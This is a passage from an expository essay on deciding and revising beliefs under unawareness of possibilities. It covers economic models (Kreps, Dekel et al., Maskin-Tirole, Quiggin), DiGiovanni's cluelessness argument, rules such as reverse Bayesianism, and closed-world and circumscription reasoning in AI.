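Kreps's formula has a weakness, which is that different lists of futures can fit the same choices. Suppose a diner chooses among menus made up of curry, soup and pie, and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Either of these lists would explain her behaviour:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Curry** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
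| **Soup** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Pie** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On list A, she will want one particular dish and be indifferent between the other two, while on list B she will always have a first, second and third choice. Menus of one, two and three dishes score 1, 2 and 3 on list A, and 3, 5 and 6 on list B. Longer menus score higher on both lists, so we can't tell from her choices which list she has in mind.

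Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by including lotteries in the menus. Suppose one menu has curry and a coin toss between soup and pie, and a second menu adds a coin toss between curry and soup. On list A, the added toss is never better than the best option on the first menu, so both menus score 2. On list B, the added toss helps in future B2, where she likes soup best and pie least. It is worth 1.5 to her there, while the best option on the first menu is worth 1, so the second menu scores 5 and the first scores 4.5. If she would pay extra for the second menu, she can't be using list A.

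They proved that choices like these pin down a single list, as long as she will rank lotteries by expected utility whichever future taste she turns out to have. The main condition is mild: she must not care about being allowed to toss coins between items already on the menu. The size of the list then measures how uncertain she is about her future wants. (Some of the conditions for the paper's stronger results were slightly too weak, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later published a correction.)

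This reveals a lot about someone's view of the future without asking her to describe it. But the list contains only the futures she allows for. If it has never occurred to her that she might want soup, the list inferred from her choices will not include that future, and she will order only the curry. Dekel and colleagues also leave open whether she foresees the futures on her list or only behaves as if she did.

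### Contracts about things nobody can describe

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that people who care only about payoffs may not need to foresee events, because they can write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details later. They were replying to the many economists who had said that real contracts leave so much out because it is hard to foresee what might happen.

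In their simplest case, a buyer will need one particular good next year, but nobody can yet say what it will be. The right good will be worth 100 to the buyer, and any other will be worth nothing. Suppose the right good will cost the seller 60 to make. The contract doesn't have to describe the good in advance, because it lets the seller propose one next year, which the buyer either accepts and pays 100 for or rejects and pays nothing. The seller has an incentive to make the right good, because the buyer would reject anything else. The seller then gains 40, and could split the gain equally by paying the buyer 20 at the outset.

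Writing a contract is harder when the good's value is also unknown beforehand and a court can't check it afterwards. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a procedure that makes lying unprofitable. Suppose the good turns out to be worth 100 to the buyer, who claims it is worth only 50 in order to pay less. The seller can challenge the claim. The buyer then pays a fine, and the seller offers a choice between no trade and buying the good at 70. A buyer who valued the good at 50 would refuse to trade, but this buyer gains 100 − 70 = 30 by accepting, which exposes the lie. If a challenge fails, the seller pays a fine twice as large, which discourages false accusations.

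Even if people can foresee the possible payoffs, an event they didn't foresee can matter as evidence of what someone did. In one of Maskin and Tirole's exceptions, a worker who makes an effort produces a blue widget and a worker who shirks produces a red one. The colour doesn't affect anyone's payoff, but parties who foresaw it could agree to pay only for blue widgets, which would reward effort perfectly. Parties who didn't foresee it have to tie pay to quality, which depends partly on luck, so a worker who makes an effort may still be paid less because of bad luck.

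The main theorem needs the stronger premise that the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs. Real unawareness often makes this premise false. Before the conservationist thought of pests, her table listed payoffs of 100, 0 and −20, but neither the −400 nor the event that would cause it. If she had known there was a 0.3 chance of a result that bad, she could have decided to leave the moth in its box without knowing about native plants. Maskin grants that it "may well be too much to expect" people to make such forecasts. The theorem also seems to need people who can consult their list of futures, because someone who only behaves as if she had a list can't announce what is on it.

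### What preparation costs

Keeping options open has no downside in the restaurant example, but it usually does. Suppose the conservationist can't name any particular harm, but gives "some serious harm" the same probability and value that the pest had earlier, 0.3 and −400. Releasing the moth everywhere at once then scores −32, as before. It would score 88 if there were no such harm, and carrying on by hand scores 0.

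She could instead try the moth on a small island first. Say the trial costs 10 and has an 80% chance of revealing the harm if there is one.

| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No harm exists, and she goes on to release the moth | 0.70 | 88 |
| The trial reveals the harm, and she stops | 0.24 | 0 |
| The trial misses the harm, and she releases the moth | 0.06 | −312 |

The total is 0.70 × 88 + 0.06 × (−312) − 10, or about 33, which is better than either of her other options. The trial is better than carrying on by hand as long as it has at least a 45% chance of revealing the harm. She has to recognise the harm when she sees it, without having to describe it beforehand.

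A trial backfires if it can't be contained. If the island is too close to the mainland, the moths can fly across, and the trial becomes the release it was meant to test. The trial can also mislead her if the plants most at risk don't grow on the island, because a clean result will then make her more willing to release the moths without making the release any safer.

Money in reserve can pay for a response to almost anything. Suppose a dollar spent on clearing cactus this year does 1 unit of good, while a dollar saved does 3 units if there is an emergency and 0.9 if there isn't. With a 0.3 chance of an emergency, the saved dollar is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.53, and saving is better than spending whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 5%. The drawback is that less work gets done in a quiet year, which can be ruinous with a fast-spreading plant. Money that would have cleared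 one valley this year may be too little for the three valleys the cactus has reached by next year. Some surprises also destroy the reserve, as when a government takes back whatever its departments have not spent.

Reversible steps usually cost more than permanent ones. A department that rents its equipment by the month can return it when a better method appears, but it pays more than if it had bought it. Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse, and Dekel and colleagues dropped this assumption because people sometimes do better by committing themselves. For example, if a conservationist is free to give up halfway, neighbouring landowners may expect that and refuse to clear their own cactus. Commitment can also protect people from temptation. Someone on a diet might cope with a menu of fruit and chocolate, or of fruit and crisps, yet rank a menu with all three below both, because it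 would tempt her whether she craved sugar or salt.

The remaining policy is to spend resources searching for more possibilities. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) works out when this is worth most. For example, suppose a farmer is equally likely to face a wet year or a dry year but has never thought of a dry one. She plants only for rain and gets 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, an average of 50. The *value of awareness* is how much her average rises once she takes both kinds of year into account. The *value of information* is how much further it rises if she also learns which one is coming.

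| How the two crops compete | Unaware of dry years | Aware, no forecast | Aware, with a forecast | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of one displaces the other | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| They partly compete | 50 | 70 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| They don't compete at all | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Quiggin proved that the two values always add up to the same total, here 50, however the crops compete. In the top row, thinking of drought doesn't help her, because any land she gives to the hardy crop reduces her harvest in a wet year. In the bottom row, she can prepare for drought without reducing that harvest, so she only needed to think of it. Searching for neglected possibilities is therefore most valuable when precautions require little sacrifice, as when a single phone call to a botanist might be enough.

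Quiggin also describes a farmer who doesn't distinguish wet years from dry ones and considers only plans that yield the same in both. In this symmetrical example, she does as well as a fully aware farmer who has no forecast, so awareness alone would gain her nothing. A steady plan can therefore substitute for foresight, although it usually lowers average income when the two kinds of year are less alike.

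Nobody can calculate the value of becoming aware of a possibility they haven't thought of, so the farmer has to judge a search by what similar searches have found. Searching takes time, and it can leave people worse off. In the experiments on lists of causes, novices who struggled to name more reasons for a failure then gave less weight to the reasons they hadn't named. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) showed that even free information can do harm. In standard theory a rational person can always ignore a useless report, but a partly aware person may misread what a change in her awareness reveals and choose worse after the report than before it.

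### Small worlds

All of these calculations assign a probability to some unnamed harm. Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility most economists still use, would have been uncomfortable applying it so widely. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Expected utility theory follows the first. Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of her life, covering every possible state of the world in full detail. Savage called this ridiculous and pointed out that nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

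Savage therefore restricted the theory to "small worlds", simplified situations in which a person can list the states and outcomes that matter. A lottery ticket is nearly a small world, but a moth release becomes one only when somebody decides what to leave out. Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience. The conservationist's mistake was a poor choice of small world, which Savage's theory has no rule against.

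The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that outside small worlds, people often do better by following simple rules than by trying to optimise. One of his examples is the 1/N rule, under which an investor splits her money equally among the N funds available and ignores their past returns. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel and two co-authors compared this rule with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of financial data, and none of the 14 was consistently better.

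Simple rules can forecast more accurately than detailed models because forecasts have two sources of error. A forecast can be off on average (bias), or it can vary with the particular data used to fit it (variance). Leaving aside unpredictable noise, the average squared error is bias² + variance. Suppose that with ten years of data a detailed model has a bias of 0 and a variance of 16, while a crude rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. The model's error is 16 and the rule's is 9 + 1 = 10. With a hundred years of data, the variances might fall to 1.6 and 0.1. The model's error would then be 1.6 and the rule's 9.1, so the detailed model would be much more accurate.

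This explains why ignoring data can help, but it isn't really about unknown unknowns, because the investor can name all her funds and only lacks good estimates of their returns. The 1/N rule gives some protection against surprises, since with ten funds the collapse of any one costs her at most a tenth of her money, whatever the cause. It won't protect her from something that hits all ten, and she can't use it to discover an eleventh fund.

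### Judging whether a model fits

The former AI researcher David Chapman argues on the website Meaningness that deciding when to use a table of probabilities, a simple rule or neither takes a separate skill, which he calls meta-rationality. By "rationality" he means formal methods such as logic and probability theory. He argues that in the everyday world nearly anything might turn out to be relevant to nearly anything else, so nobody can list everything that could spoil even a simple plan, such as crossing a river in a rowing boat. No formal method can therefore guarantee a correct or optimal answer.

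Formal reasoning nevertheless works much of the time, and Chapman gives three explanations:

- People pretend that they know all the relevant factors, and get away with it.
- They change the world to fit the model. A railway company, for instance, fences off its track so that its timetable can ignore cows.
- They check the answer against reality before relying on it.

All of these can go well or badly, and there is no formula for choosing the one that suits a given case. The conservationist got the first wrong. An island trial would have been one way to do the third.

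Chapman's other suggestion is to deal with problems when they arise, which is close to Savage's second proverb. Someone standing at the river can see whether the boat has a hole in it. Chapman concedes that this approach can leave people without good options, and considers formal planning most valuable where such mistakes are likely or would have serious consequences. This is a serious limitation for anyone releasing an animal that breeds, because they may be unable to undo a problem by the time they see it.

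Bayesians, who hold that people should reason with probabilities and choose by expected utility, can accept most of this, but they reply that anyone who recommends a simple rule needs a reason to expect it to do well in the case at hand. An investor who learns that one of the ten funds is a fraud should stop dividing her money equally. Her reason for following the rule was a belief about its likely results, and a Bayesian can add "follow the rule" to the table as another option. It will often score best, because careful estimation takes time and goes wrong when data are scarce. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill add that unawareness is no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information about the consequences but can still weigh the possibilities.

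A bolder reply uses a construction by the economist Peter Fishburn, which treats every possible combination of payoffs as a state instead of listing events. If the options are buying, saving and investing, each state is a set of three numbers, one payoff for each option. This list of states is complete by design. But Dekel et al. point out that to apply Savage's theory to it, a person choosing among the three options would have to rank every possible way of assigning a payoff to each state. Most of these assignments correspond to options that nobody could ever be offered, so no observer could check the rankings.

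The first reply seems right about what makes a rule good, but it is less convincing as a method, because the Bayesian also has to construct her table somehow. She can use probability theory to compare the models she has thought of. If all of them are bad, the comparison will still favor the least bad, and she has to notice in some other way that it isn't good enough to act on. The formula for expected utility doesn't supply that skill, and whether we call it part of rationality is mostly a choice of words.

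### Effects that reach too far

The conservationist can learn from other releases, but people who want to improve the very long-run future have no comparable cases to learn from. In a series of posts that includes *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such people have no grounds for preferring any action to any other. By "impartial altruists" he means people who give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time.

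DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to think that A's value would be higher than B's, lower or equal.
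3. Our grasp of consequences across the whole future is that coarse, partly because there are so many we haven't thought of.

DiGiovanni objects to giving the unforeseen consequences a single value, because any particular number would be arbitrary. He would have us consider every reasonable way of filling in the blanks, and prefer A only if it comes out ahead on all of them. Suppose there are two reasonable ways, with made-up values:

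| | First way | Second way | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | A = 10, B = 4 | A = 3, B = 1 | A is better |
| **Case 2** | A = 10, B = 4 | A = −6, B = 1 | No comparison |

In case 1, A's values run from 3 to 10 and B's from 1 to 4. These ranges overlap, but A's value is higher than B's in both ways, so we can still prefer A. In case 2, which option is better depends on which of the two ways we use, and we have no basis for choosing between them. The options aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to A would make it better than B, but we still can't say which is better after raising A's values to 11 and −5.

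DiGiovanni limits the argument, which would be absurd if it also applied to choosing a birthday present. He thinks we can trust our judgment where we understand how our actions produce their effects and have often succeeded in similar cases. He argues that we have neither that understanding nor that record of success with the far future. People who try to improve it have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad. One of his main examples is work to reduce the danger from advanced AI, which looks clearly beneficial until one tries to trace its effects on competition between companies, wars and whatever civilisation comes afterwards.

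He thinks honesty, compassion and loyalty to particular people can still guide us, because they don't depend on a sum over the whole future.

### Replies to DiGiovanni

The most natural reply is that if we have no idea whether unforeseen effects are good or bad, we should count them as zero on average and decide by the effects we can see. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction doesn't make the good and bad effects equal, and that learning of one new effect should change our view of the others. The second point isn't decisive by itself. Before anyone tosses a coin of unknown bias, it can be reasonable to treat heads and tails alike, even though the first few tosses will change that. The argument is stronger if it starts from the effects we have already discovered, since these are evidence about what remains undiscovered, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they balanced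 exactly.

Another reply, from Gregory Lewis, is that our hunches about the long run need only be slightly better than chance to tip every comparison one way or the other. This challenges the second premise, since a weak reason is still a reason. DiGiovanni responds that nobody has direct evidence that such hunches track the truth, and that they may instead reflect which ideas interest us. He grants that good short-term forecasters provide some evidence in favour of human judgment, but he sees no principled way to weigh it against the rest of the evidence.

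A technical objection is that someone who refuses to compare options can be exploited. Suppose she has A, can't compare it with B, and agrees to swap it for B. Then a trader offers her A minus a dollar in exchange for B. She can't compare those either, so she swaps again and ends up a dollar poorer. The argument works only if each choice should depend solely on what lies ahead. If she can also take into account that she once had A, she can refuse the second trade. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his own first premise. But even if he is wrong, the objection shows only that gaps in her preferences can leave her worse off, not whether A or B does more good.

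Richard Ngo asks why the argument stops at the far future, since we never have precise models of our ordinary choices either and overlook things in those too, yet we aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni says comparisons fail past a threshold, when they depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This threshold is reasonable, but deciding which side of it a given decision falls on takes judgment, and the conservationist's release might fall on either side.

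Another response is "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and acting on the rest instead of on the total. This rejects the first premise and would probably favour helping people now. An essay that shared second prize in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument defends a version of bracketing. As Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026), the competition drew 76 essays, and Elliott Thornley won first prize with an essay about "third actions and mixed actions". The judges, who included DiGiovanni, decided against awarding a further prize of up to $50,000.

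Some readers may accept the first two premises but think we understand enough to compare at least some actions. For example, they might think that impartial altruists should save their resources until they understand more. DiGiovanni allows for this view, provided that the case for saving doesn't itself rest on arbitrary guesses. That condition is hard to meet, because saved money also affects the far future, and whoever eventually spends it may have purposes that the saver never imagined.

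## Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

Savings, trials and reversible steps leave room to respond to a surprise, but people still have to decide what to believe. A tenant who realises that the owner might sell the flat has to assign this possibility some probability and lower the probability of something else.

### Why the usual rule doesn't apply

The usual rule for learning is conditionalisation. Someone who learns that A is true should adopt, for any other claim B, the credence she already had in B on the supposition that A is true:

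new P(B) = P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In the drought example, the conservationist has a credence of 0.5 in a drought and 0.3 in a drought in which the moth would eat the cactus. If she learns that a drought is coming, her credence that the moth would eat the cactus becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. But before she thinks of pests, she has no credence in "the moth becomes a pest" or in any combination that includes it, so she has no numbers to put in the formula. And when she does think of pests, she learns only that something might be true.

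Steele and Stefánsson point out that conditionalisation is conservative. A person who learns A becomes certain of A but keeps all her credences conditional on A. Many theorists have looked for a similarly conservative rule for discoveries.

### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known candidate comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Take any two old possibilities that exclude each other and had positive probability. The ratio between their probabilities should be the same after the discovery (P⁺) as before it (P):

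P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose the tenant has a credence of 0.6 that the flat will be available at a higher rent and 0.4 that it will be available at the same or a lower rent. The tenant then realises that the owner might sell, and assigns a credence of 0.25 to a sale. The tenant splits the remaining 0.75 between the old possibilities in the same proportions as before.

| | Before | After |
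|---|---|---|
| **Available at a higher rent** | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| **Available at the same or a lower rent** | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| **Not available, because sold** | (not considered) | 0.25 |

The rule is called "reverse" because it adds a possibility, whereas ordinary learning removes them. If the owner later promises not to sell, the tenant can conditionalise on the promise and recover the earlier probabilities, 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4.

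Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the sale should get. The tenant could have chosen 0.05 or 0.9 and still kept the ratio at 3 to 2. When a discovery only splits old possibilities into finer ones, the old credences should stay the same. The conservationist gave the pest a probability of 0.3 whether or not the moth also ate the cactus. She followed this form of the rule because her credence that the moth would eat the cactus stayed at 0.9.

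Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Their main idea is that thinking of a new state shouldn't change how someone ranks her options if she supposes that one of the old states is true. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

### When the discovery is evidence

Some discoveries bear on the old possibilities, and then it seems wrong to keep the ratios between their probabilities the same. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not considered. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to the possibility that the two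 are just good friends.

Some made-up numbers help to explain this. Suppose that before that evening, his credence in an affair was 0.05 and his credence in friendship was 0.95. He thought such a visit had a chance of 0.8 if there was an affair and 0.01 if there wasn't. After seeing the visit, his credence in an affair should be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0095), or 81%. Once he thinks of the party, he has to redo the calculation with friendship split in two:

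| | Credence before the visit | Chance of the visit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Affair** | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 |
| **Friends, planning a party** | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 |
| **Friends, no party** | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

His credence in an affair falls to 0.040 / 0.089, or 45%. He starts both calculations with the same odds on friendship, but friendship now explains the visit much better. If he had applied reverse Bayesianism to the credences he held after the visit, he would have kept the odds at about 4 to 1 in favour of an affair, even though he had just found an innocent explanation for his only evidence.

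Steele and Stefánsson also discuss an example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and a spectator believes that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion. Her credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in a lion. Then she realises that some of the coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Her credence in heads should stay at 0.5, because the coin is fair, so any credence she gives to Stonehenge has to come from her credence in a lion. If she thinks one coin in ten has Stonehenge, her credence in a lion falls to 0.45, and its ratio to her credence in heads is no longer 1 to 1.

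The conservationist may also have been wrong to keep her credence that the moth would eat the cactus at 0.9. A moth that attacks native plants may be less likely to eat cactus. If she thinks the probability that such a moth would eat it is 0.6, her overall credence should fall to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Releasing the moth then scores about −43 instead of −32. This doesn't change her choice, but it could have if the moth were a milder pest.

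A defender of the rule might say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different claim once the party is on the list, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and the man would certainly not describe his change of mind that way. Another defence is that he revises in two stages, first adding the party with the old ratios intact and then learning something further. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second stage. The calculation above suggests that weighing his old evidence again could prompt it. But if the ratios hold only until he reconsiders his evidence, the rule does little to help him decide what to believe in the end.

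Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule. The ratio of a person's credences in two old possibilities should stay the same if the discovery favours neither over the other, and if her credences in both are unchanged supposing her old assumptions are true. The tenant's revision can meet both conditions, because a sale would exclude both levels of rent. But suppose thinking about a sale makes the tenant suspect the owner is short of money. A higher rent then becomes more likely even if there is no sale, so the second condition fails.

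Steele and Stefánsson admit that this restricted rule is not a substantive norm, because its conclusion follows logically from its conditions. People can still use it to check whether their old ratios are safe to keep. They doubt that any general conservative rule exists, because there is no clear boundary between the credences a discovery affects and those it doesn't.

### Splitting old possibilities

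De Canson treats all awareness growth as refinement, in which one becomes able to distinguish possibilities one used to lump together. On this view, the tenant always had a credence in "not available at any rent" but had not distinguished a sale from, for example, a fire. The old claims remain after every discovery, so there is no question of whether they still mean the same thing.

However, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 leave 0 for everything else, and splitting 0 can't produce 0.25. De Canson's tenant would need to have reserved some credence for other possibilities from the start, with a split such as 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. This suits a tenant who was never quite sure that the flat would stay available, but it is harder to apply to one who took that for granted.

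People often discover a possibility and learn something about it at the same time. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient who knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms. His credences are 1/2 in disease A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. His doctor calls to say that researchers have found two variants of C, and that his tests rule out the second. The patient can't conditionalise on this directly, because he had no credence in either variant.

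In Piermont's solution, the patient first extends his old credences to cover the new possibilities, keeping the old totals, and then conditionalises on the news in the ordinary way.

| | A | B | C, first variant | C, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extended credences** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **After the news** | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

He can divide C unequally. If he gave the first variant a probability of only 1/16, disease A's probability would become 8/13. However he divides C, A remains twice as likely as B, and A's final probability is between 1/2 and 2/3.

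Piermont's account constrains people much less when the news introduces a distinction within every old possibility. Suppose a film-goer thinks a foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, and has never considered how difficult its language might be. The cinema then announces that the language is simple. If she associates simple language with thrillers, she might assign a probability of 0.45 each to a simple thriller and a difficult comedy, and 0.05 each to a difficult thriller and a simple comedy. Ruling out the difficult films then leaves her 90% confident of a thriller. With the opposite association she would end up at 10%, and the account permits both. The only constraint is that she can't start believing in something she had considered impossible. Piermont calls this kind of learning a paradigm shift, and thinks a general rule should allow it.

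This film-goer comes from another of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, but in their version the cinema announces nothing. She realises that the difficulty of the language matters and, because she knows the owner is simple-minded, becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Piermont's account doesn't allow this, because its first step leaves the two genres at 50% each and she has no news to conditionalise on. Steele and Stefánsson's verdict seems more natural, because she now sees what a fact she already knew about the cinema implies.

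### Expecting to change one's mind

Someone who expects to become more aware can ask in advance what her credences are likely to become. Steele and Stefánsson propose a norm for this, which they call Awareness Reflection. If a person predicts that the only change between now and some later time will be that she becomes more aware, her present credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences she thinks she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

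P(A) = Σ P(her later credences will be Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(A)

The informal argument is that her later self will be just as rational and well informed, and more aware, so she has no reason not to defer to it. The argument doesn't hold if she expects to take a mind-altering drug or have an experience that transforms her whole outlook, and the norm excludes such cases.

There is also a betting argument. Take the beachgoer who suspects that she has forgotten some kind of weather. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her credence in sunshine will fall to 0.3 when she remembers what it is. Yet on the supposition that this happens, her present credence in sunshine is 0.4. A bookmaker can exploit the difference:

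- He sells her a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if it is sunny. He will refund the price if her credence does not fall to 0.3.
- He also sells her a side bet for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if her credence does fall to 0.3.

Both prices are fair by her own credences. If her credence doesn't fall, she gets the refund and loses 5 cents on the side bet. If it does fall, she makes 5 cents on the side bet, but she now values the ticket at 30 cents and will sell it back for that, at a loss of 10 cents. Either way she ends up 5 cents poorer, regardless of the weather.

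She needs credences about her own future credences, though neither she nor the bookmaker needs to know what she will remember. Steele and Stefánsson accept that if she has no such credences, the argument supports only a weaker norm. The argument also doesn't apply to the conservationist when she releases the moth, because she doesn't expect to discover anything.

Awareness Reflection permits revisions that reverse Bayesianism forbids. Suppose the beachgoer now has a credence of 0.4 in sun and 0.4 in cloud, and thinks these two futures are equally likely:

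| | Sun | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| **First possible future** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Second possible future** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The averages match her present credences, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain that one kind of weather will soon seem three times as likely to her as the other, though they now seem equally likely. She therefore expects to violate reverse Bayesianism whatever happens. No one can plan to satisfy reverse Bayesianism while violating Awareness Reflection, because if she plans to keep her old credences when she fills in the missing possibility, the average of her planned credences will match them. Reverse Bayesianism therefore requires more than Awareness Reflection, and the betting argument doesn't support the extra requirement.

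Steele and Stefánsson extend the idea to preferences. If a conservationist predicts that an hour with a botanist would make her aware of more possibilities and put her off releasing the moth, she should already not want to release it. Otherwise she would be willing to pay to stop her better-informed self from changing the plan.

### Experiments with urns

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people revise their beliefs as Karni and Vierø's rule requires. In the first experiment, participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked with a prize of 190, and estimated how likely each prize was. The experimenters then revealed a second urn containing a new prize, added its contents to the first, and asked participants to estimate the likelihoods again.

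Here the rule is clearly right, because the old balls are still in the urn in the same numbers. If the experimenters had added 20 balls with a new prize, the old balls' true proportions would have fallen from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.30, matching the tenant's credences. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule. But before the surprise, they had on average given no probability to prizes they hadn't seen, even when the experimenters had warned them that new ones might appear.

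In the second experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn without knowing which colours it might contain. When a new colour appeared, they again revised their beliefs roughly as the rule requires, although they made well-known mistakes in ordinary Bayesian updating. After 30 draws, about a third of them still expected an unseen colour.

Becker and his colleagues found no evidence that cognitive ability was related to how people formed or revised these beliefs. This hints that responding to a discovery may not depend much on intelligence. But the urn task is unusually simple, because participants don't have to work out whether a new colour is evidence about the old ones.

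*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, adds an exception. Participants kept to the rule when the new world still contained elements of the old one. But if a "regime change" was possible, they eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's doubt that any one conservative rule suits every discovery.

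### Responding and discovering

Steele and Stefánsson compare an unaware person to a driver who can't see the potholes in the road but can react to hitting one in better or worse ways. The rules above are attempts to describe the better ways. They conflict in places, but a person can try to follow any of them as soon as she makes a discovery, because she can then compare her old credences with her new ones.

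A rule for making the discovery is much harder to state, since nobody can decide to think of a particular possibility without already having it in mind. "Look for other explanations before accusing anybody" is a sensible rule, and the suspicious man may well have broken it. But if he had spent the whole evening looking and the party still hadn't occurred to him, he would have been wrong about his partner, and it is hard to name a requirement of rationality that he would have violated.

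## How open-world AI systems represent and handle novelty

A person who can't think of a possibility may still discover it by accident or hear about it from someone else. Anyone who programs a machine to plan must decide in advance how it will treat things missing from its data, and whether it can add them later. For decades, programmers usually had the machine treat whatever was missing as false.

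### Whatever isn't listed is false

A program that treats any statement missing from its database as false is making what Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the closed-world assumption. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Under the open-world assumption, the program would draw no conclusion, because the missing entry might be a gap in the data.

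The closed-world assumption saves a lot of work. In another of Reiter's examples, a school has four teachers and three students, which makes twelve possible pairs. The database lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student, and nobody has to enter the other eight. When asked who does not teach student B, a program using the assumption returns two teachers, while a program without it can't return any.

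Reiter acknowledged that the assumption requires total knowledge of the subject, but thought it was justified in most applications. It is reasonable for an airline's list of flights, because the airline decides which flights it has. We can't assume on the same grounds that a list of a moth's possible effects is complete, because nobody decides what the moth will eat.

The assumption can even contradict the data. If a database records that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2 but not which, the program can't prove that it leaves from gate 1, so it assumes that it doesn't. It assumes the same about gate 2, which contradicts the record that the flight leaves from one of them. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a large class of databases that exclude such "either-or" facts.

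Planning programs can make a similar assumption about events. Cassandra, a 1990s planner that Pryor and Collins describe in *Planning for Contingencies*, can produce plans such as "take Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland". It can even plan around a drinks machine that fails for unknown reasons. But it assumes that all sources of uncertainty and all their possible outcomes are known, so it doesn't prepare for any others.

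### McCarthy's boat

Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem. John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. If we rule it out, he suggests a helicopter. When we give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

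His logic is sound, because a complete rule for crossing a river by rowing boat would have to require that the oars are present, unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and somebody could always think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. He didn't think probabilities would solve it, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

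His remedy, which he called circumscription, works like this:

1. Write the rule with a general exception: a boat can cross a river unless *something* prevents it.
2. Write down what is known to prevent it, such as a leak or a lack of oars.
3. Work out which obstacles follow from the facts about this particular boat.
4. Assume that there are no others. If the facts imply no obstacle, conclude that the boat will do.

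If the program later learns that the boat leaks, step 3 produces an obstacle and the program withdraws its conclusion. This can't happen in ordinary logic, because adding premises never makes a valid proof invalid. Logicians call reasoning that can lose conclusions this way "nonmonotonic".

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, rewrote rules such as "birds can fly" using the word "abnormal". A bird can fly unless it is abnormal in a certain respect, and ostriches and penguins are abnormal in that respect. The rule specifies a respect because a bird that can't fly may still have ordinary feathers. McCarthy wrote that "there is no fixed space of all possibilities", and a programmer who hears of another flightless bird can add it without rewriting the rule.

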